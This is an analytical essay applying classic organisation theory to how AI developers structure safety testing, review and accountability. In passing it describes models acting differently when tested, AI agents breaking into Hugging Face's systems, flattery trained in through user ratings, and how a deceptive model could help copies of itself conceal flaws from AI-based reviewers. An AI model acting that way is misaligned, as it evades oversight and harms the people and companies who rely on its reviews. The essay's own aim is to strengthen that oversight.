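Safety staff need different controls for projects and continuous processes. At the end of a project, people can examine the finished item and decide what to do with it, while a continuous process suits monitors and alarms. Information also has to pass between the two. Dawson describes two engineering factories, Hollington and Rose, where departments disagreed about how far each order had got. The researchers attributed this to the complexity of the work and not only to poor communication, because nobody could collect all the information with the time and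 money available.

A release review can miss changes to a model if engineers are still working on it while testers examine one version. METR did not have the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI eventually released when it tested the model. After a release, the company can still change the filters, the tools the model can use or the computing power used for each answer, so customers may soon be using a system the reviewers never examined.

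### Behaviour that nobody specified

Perrow's 1967 article, *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations*, classifies organisations by how often workers meet exceptional cases and whether they can resolve them by analysis or have to rely on experience and guesswork. Work in an ordinary steel mill is routine because exceptions are few and can be analysed. A company that builds heavy machinery meets many exceptions, but its engineers can work them out. Makers of speciality glass meet few exceptions but depend on craft knowledge. Aerospace was Perrow's example of nonroutine work, with many exceptions and no reliable way to analyse them. He expected such work to go best when the people closest to it had wide discretion.

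Different parts of an AI developer belong in different cells of this grid. A failed chip in a data centre is an engineering problem, because technicians can trace the fault. Unwanted model behaviour is usually nonroutine, because staff can see that an answer is bad but cannot trace it to anything in the training. Perrow's advice also seems right for the people who test models, because they need freedom to follow up odd results.

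However, the grid counts only the exceptions that workers notice. A steel worker will usually notice a cracked plate, but a model answers most requests without any staff watching. Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 goes seriously wrong. If its monitoring catches 5% of those 1,000 failures, staff see 50 and may conclude that the work is fairly routine. If the developer spent less on monitoring, the work would seem even more routine.

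The lack of a usable specification is a bigger problem. A factory inspector can compare a bolt with a drawing that gives its width to a tenth of a millimetre. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how a model should behave, but in ordinary language, and nobody can check the numbers that make up a model against it. Inspecting more copies of a model doesn't help either, because they are all identical. The variation comes from what people ask. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 different ten-word messages. Most of these are nonsense, but the rest are still too many for an inspector to test.

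If an inspector tests a model on 3,000 randomly chosen customer requests and finds no failure, the failure rate for such requests is probably below 1 in 1,000, because a model with that failure rate would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). This is useful evidence about ordinary use, but people trying to get round the safeguards don't choose requests at random, and models can behave differently when people are testing them. Safety testing is therefore more like exploration than inspection, and how much a clean result shows depends on how well the testers searched for failures.

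Perrow's later work on accidents fits AI developers better. *Theorizing about organizations*, a 2019 essay on his ideas, explains that he sorted tasks by whether their parts interact in simple or complex ways and by how tightly one event is coupled to the next. He found disasters most likely where interactions are complex and coupling is tight. The Hugging Face attack involved complex interactions, since the agents worked together in ways OpenAI had not intended. Developers may not be able to remove that complexity, but they can loosen the coupling by releasing a model to a few customers first, or by making agents wait for approval before they act outside a test.

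### Users inside the technical core

Thompson sorted technologies by how their steps depend on one another. In a long-linked technology, such as an assembly line, each step needs the one before it. A mediating technology connects customers, as a bank connects depositors with borrowers. In an intensive technology, such as a hospital, staff choose each treatment according to how the patient responded to the last one. Kamps and Pólos note that Thompson also distinguished three forms of interdependence. Mediating technologies correspond to pooled interdependence, where units share resources but work separately, long-linked technologies to sequential interdependence, and intensive technologies to reciprocal interdependence.

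An AI developer fits all three categories. Its work runs in sequence, from collecting data to training, testing and release. Thousands of customers who never deal with one another share the same model, much as a bank's customers share its funds. Late in training, staff choose the next change according to how the model responded to the last one, as doctors do when adjusting a patient's treatment.

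Thompson also predicted how each kind of organisation would grow. According to the propositions Nickols lists, long-linked organisations expand through vertical integration, taking over earlier or later steps in the chain. Mediating organisations expand by serving more people, and intensive ones by incorporating the object they work on, as a hospital does when it admits a patient. AI developers fit these predictions quite well. They secure their own data centres and offer free access to attract users, and some train new models on users' conversations.

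Users' conversations with AI models do not fit easily with Thompson's advice to shield an organisation's main productive work, its technical core. A steelmaker's customers can disrupt its core by ordering too much or too little, but they don't alter the steel. In *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston call AI the first technology that is fundamentally reshaped by use. That claim needs some qualification for frontier models, whose weights generally stay fixed during use. Users affect the core later, when the developer trains the next version on their conversations or ratings.

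For safety work, this means that customers can cause faults in manufacture as well as in use. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o flatter people excessively. The company later explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Users had helped to make the model worse by rating answers they liked, without anyone attacking it. A developer can filter material from users and delay its use, which Thompson calls buffering, but if it shuts users out completely, it loses one of its best sources of information about what the model does.

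### Researchers who are also engineers

Mintzberg opens *Structure in Fives* with a small pottery studio. As it grows, a manager takes over supervising five potters. Later an analyst divides the work so that each person does one task, following standard instructions. Mintzberg based his five configurations on such differences in coordination. In a simple structure the boss gives orders, and in a machine bureaucracy managers standardise the tasks. A professional bureaucracy, such as a hospital, relies on skills its staff learned elsewhere. The headquarters of a divisionalised company judges each division by its results. In an adhocracy, specialists form project teams and adjust to one another as they work.

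AI research looks much like what Mintzberg calls an adhocracy, but an adhocracy brings together people with different expertise, while AI developers increasingly want one person to have several kinds. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) argues from job advertisements and hiring accounts that research and engineering have merged. Anthropic gives all its technical staff the same job title, and engineers are often first authors on its papers. OpenAI wants its research engineers to build very large computing systems and contribute to the science behind the algorithms. One new research scientist at Meta had essentially a standard software engineering interview.

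Job advertisements are better evidence of what companies want than of what their employees do. Microsoft still has a separate research division, although its researchers also write code. Piskala argues that flexible roles get research into products faster, but does not measure this.

If the argument is right, companies lose some of the natural points for a safety check. A reviewer can check a design when one department hands it to another to build, but there is no such handover when the same few people have an idea, write the code and start the training run, so the company has to deliberately add a point where work stops for review.

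An example from Piskala also shows how hard it is to decide which changes need a safety review. Large models train on many machines at once, which must regularly combine their proposed adjustments to the weights. Engineers can speed this up by improving how the machines exchange information or by making them exchange it less often. Improving the exchange is mostly computer systems work, but making it less frequent alters the learning process and may produce a slightly different model. Both could be recorded as work on training speed, so a reviewer who looked only at changes labelled "research" could miss the one that affected the model.

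Safety testers also lack the backing of a profession independent of their employer, which Mintzberg's hospital doctors have. A doctor who refuses an unsafe order can appeal to the standards of the profession that trained and licensed her. No equivalent body licenses people to test AI models, so a tester who objects to a launch has to rely on the company's own rules and whatever authority it has given her.

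### Profit and a public purpose

*Formal Organizations* (Blau and Scott, 1962) classifies organisations by which group benefits most from them. Textbooks such as *What is an Organization?* still teach its four types. Mutual-benefit associations, such as trade unions, serve their members; businesses serve their owners; service organisations, such as schools, serve their clients; and commonweal organisations, such as fire services, serve the public at large.

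Blau and Scott thought each type of organisation had its own central problem. A business has to operate efficiently in a competitive market, while a commonweal organisation has to stay under public control. An AI developer's type therefore affects how much external accountability people should expect from it. Anthropic and OpenAI have shareholders and compete hard, which makes them businesses. But both are also public benefit corporations whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity, and neither gives the public much control.

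One way to settle the matter is to judge organisations by their operative goals, meaning the ends their actual policies serve, rather than by their stated purpose. *Cui Bono?*, an article on public and private goals in nonprofit organisations, takes this approach. For an AI developer, the relevant policies would include how much computing power it gives safety staff and what it does when a launch date conflicts with a test. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI reportedly failed to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, but it also put GPT-6 Astra in the most restrictive category for cybersecurity when it could have argued for a lower one.

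A deeper difficulty is that both goals often lead to the same decision. If Anthropic is right that it has to stay at the frontier to do good, almost any profitable release also serves the mission, and outsiders can't tell from the release which goal prompted it. A related study of 25 charitable foundations, also titled *Cui Bono?*, treats public and private goals as two continuing influences on how an organisation designs itself. On that view, it is probably a mistake to look for an AI developer's one true goal. An auditor would learn more from cases where safety clearly cost money, so companies should record delays that staff requested and managers refused.

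Classifying organisations by who benefits from them also leaves out those they harm. Hugging Face, for example, was neither an owner nor a client of OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

### A product that does the company's own work

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. Mintzberg came closest to anticipating such a company. In his "administrative adhocracy", specialists run projects for their own organisation, and managers automate its routine production or move it elsewhere. He thought automation would make an organisation less bureaucratic, because machines don't need the close supervision that managers impose on people with dull, repetitive jobs. That made sense for machines that only repeated a fixed task, but managers have to supervise machines too when they write software and run experiments.

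All five schemes assume that workers, tools and products are different things. Perrow, for example, defined technology as what a person does to an object, with or without tools. At an AI developer, a model may be the object staff are trying to improve, a tool they use to improve it, and a substitute for some of the staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic also use models to monitor and test other models. METR's researchers relied on a model to search the Hugging Face records, which included work by copies of the same model.

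Safety staff often add a second check to catch what the first one missed. If two reviewers each miss one flaw in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and overlooks the same flaws, they still miss one in ten. Real pairs fall somewhere in between, but copies of one model are likely to miss close to one in ten. If another copy wrote the code, the code's flaws may be the kind that the reviewers tend to overlook.

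The three lines model has the same weakness if one AI model writes the code, helps the specialists who challenge it and summarises the records for internal audit. The organisation chart would still show three lines, but the same blind spot could affect all of them. A deceptive model would be worse than a careless one, because one copy could help conceal what another had done.

Developers could reduce the problem by using a different kind of model as the reviewer, or an older one that staff understand better. They could also test the reviewer by planting known flaws in the code. If it finds 150 of 200 planted flaws, it misses about a quarter of flaws like those. Staff can also examine a random sample of what it approved. All of this takes staff time, and saving that time is one of the main reasons for giving the work to a model. If AI doubles the amount of code while the number of human reviewers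 stays the same, each change gets half as much human attention.

### What hospitals, drug makers and software firms have in common with AI

A defender of the older schemes would reply that they are ideal types, simplified models that no real organisation matches exactly. Mixed organisations are common, and Woodward included two categories for combined systems, such as making standard components in large batches and then assembling them in different ways. Dawson gives the example of British Rail, which overhauled old steam locomotives one at a time, built prototype power cars in small batches and produced mainline coaches in large ones. An analyst can classify each part of such an organisation separately.

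Several of the difficulties in classifying AI developers also have precedents in other organisations. A hospital's patients are part of its core operations, and it may serve patients, owners and the public at once. Drug makers spend years developing a drug as a single project, then manufacture it continuously, and sometimes discover side effects only after people have started taking it. Software firms learned from their users and blurred staff roles before large language models existed.

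Even a classification that fit better might not explain much about AI developers. Van Niekerk reports that later studies of 43 and 55 firms mostly supported Woodward, but that the large Aston studies of the 1960s gave technology only a secondary role in explaining how organisations work. Dawson describes a comparison of English and French oil refineries that used similar technology but had very different relations between workers and managers. Two AI developers with the same technology could likewise differ greatly in how they treat someone who reports a problem.

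This reply deals well with mixed production, mixed goals, merged roles and users in the core, but only partly with behaviour that people discover after making the product. A drug maker can check the purity of every batch, and a developer can just as easily confirm that it is serving the model it tested, by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. Neither check reveals side effects. Drug makers look for those in clinical trials, which test a drug for particular conditions in particular groups of patients. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, so no trial can cover most of what people will do with it, which is a large difference from drugs, though one of degree.

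The reply is weakest when the product controls itself, although even this has a partial precedent. Programmers have long used a compiler, the software that turns their code into machine instructions, to build the compiler's next version. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could pass a hidden back door to its successors this way without leaving a trace in the code that people read. But a compiler doesn't decide what to build next or judge whether the result is safe. AI models now do some of both, and none of the five schemes covers this.

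### Matching control with accountability

Grote and colleagues ask who can control an AI system and who has to answer for it, an alternative that does not require assigning a company to a type. By their definition, a person has control if she understands what is happening and can influence it predictably. They use Bovens's definition of accountability. They argue that risks fall when the same people have both control and accountability, because control enables them to prevent harm and accountability gives them a reason to.

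Harm is more likely when control and accountability come apart. A doctor may have to answer for a diagnosis that relied on an AI system she couldn't understand, while a company that could have made the system clearer answers to nobody. Grote and colleagues expect responsibility to shift as systems become more autonomous and adaptive:

| How far the system learns and acts by itself | Who can control it | Who should answer for it |
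|---|---|---|
| A little | Users, if developers make the system understandable | Users for the results, developers for how the system works |
| Moderately | Mainly developers, for instance by freezing the system once it is accurate enough | Developers |
| A great deal | Nobody fully, though developers can limit where and how people use it | Developers, or senior managers if they push ahead without adequate testing |

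Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to answer customers' questions. The bank decides which accounts the model can access, so it should be responsible if the model can move money without approval. The developer should be responsible for the training and the filters. Neither can predict how the model will respond to every message, but the developer's executives decided to sell it for this purpose, and the theory would hold those executives responsible for that decision.

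Moving responsibility up to senior managers closes a loophole. If people had to answer only for what they could control, a developer could reduce its responsibility by building models it understood less well. Senior managers may not control everything a model does, but they decide whether to train it, how long to test it and when to release it.

The theory is less convincing about how companies would come to accept this. Grote and colleagues want developers, users and managers to negotiate how to divide control and accountability, and to share information freely. In one of their examples, researchers and a public health agency built a tool for tracing Covid-19 contacts, and chose a model that everyone could understand over a slightly more accurate but far more complex one. They could agree on this because they could talk to each other. A frontier developer has too many users to negotiate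 with, and most of them accept its terms.

Grote and colleagues recognise that powerful parties usually get better terms, and hope that a shared norm of accountability will restrain them. The autumn's talks over what outside evaluators could publish are not encouraging, because Anthropic decided how much to concede. It reportedly did soften its position, so negotiation may achieve something.

The theory also leaves out much of what worries people about frontier models. It deals with whether a system does what its makers and users intend, so it largely excludes deliberate misuse, such as building weapons. It assumes a simple case where one company develops a system for another, and it does not cover pressure from competitors. Developers already routinely apply one of its remedies by freezing a model's weights before release, but they still can't reliably predict how the model will behave.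 Grote and colleagues support their six propositions with cases from other people's research and leave testing them to future studies.

The theory is still useful for assigning particular safety tasks, including those that a developer gives to a model. Grote and colleagues raise the possibility of technical systems one day being accountable themselves. Under Bovens's definition, an accountable model would have to be able to face consequences, and it is unclear what those would be. Until someone works that out, the manager who lets a model approve code changes should answer for what it approves, and the company should give her enough staff to check its work and the authority to switch it off.
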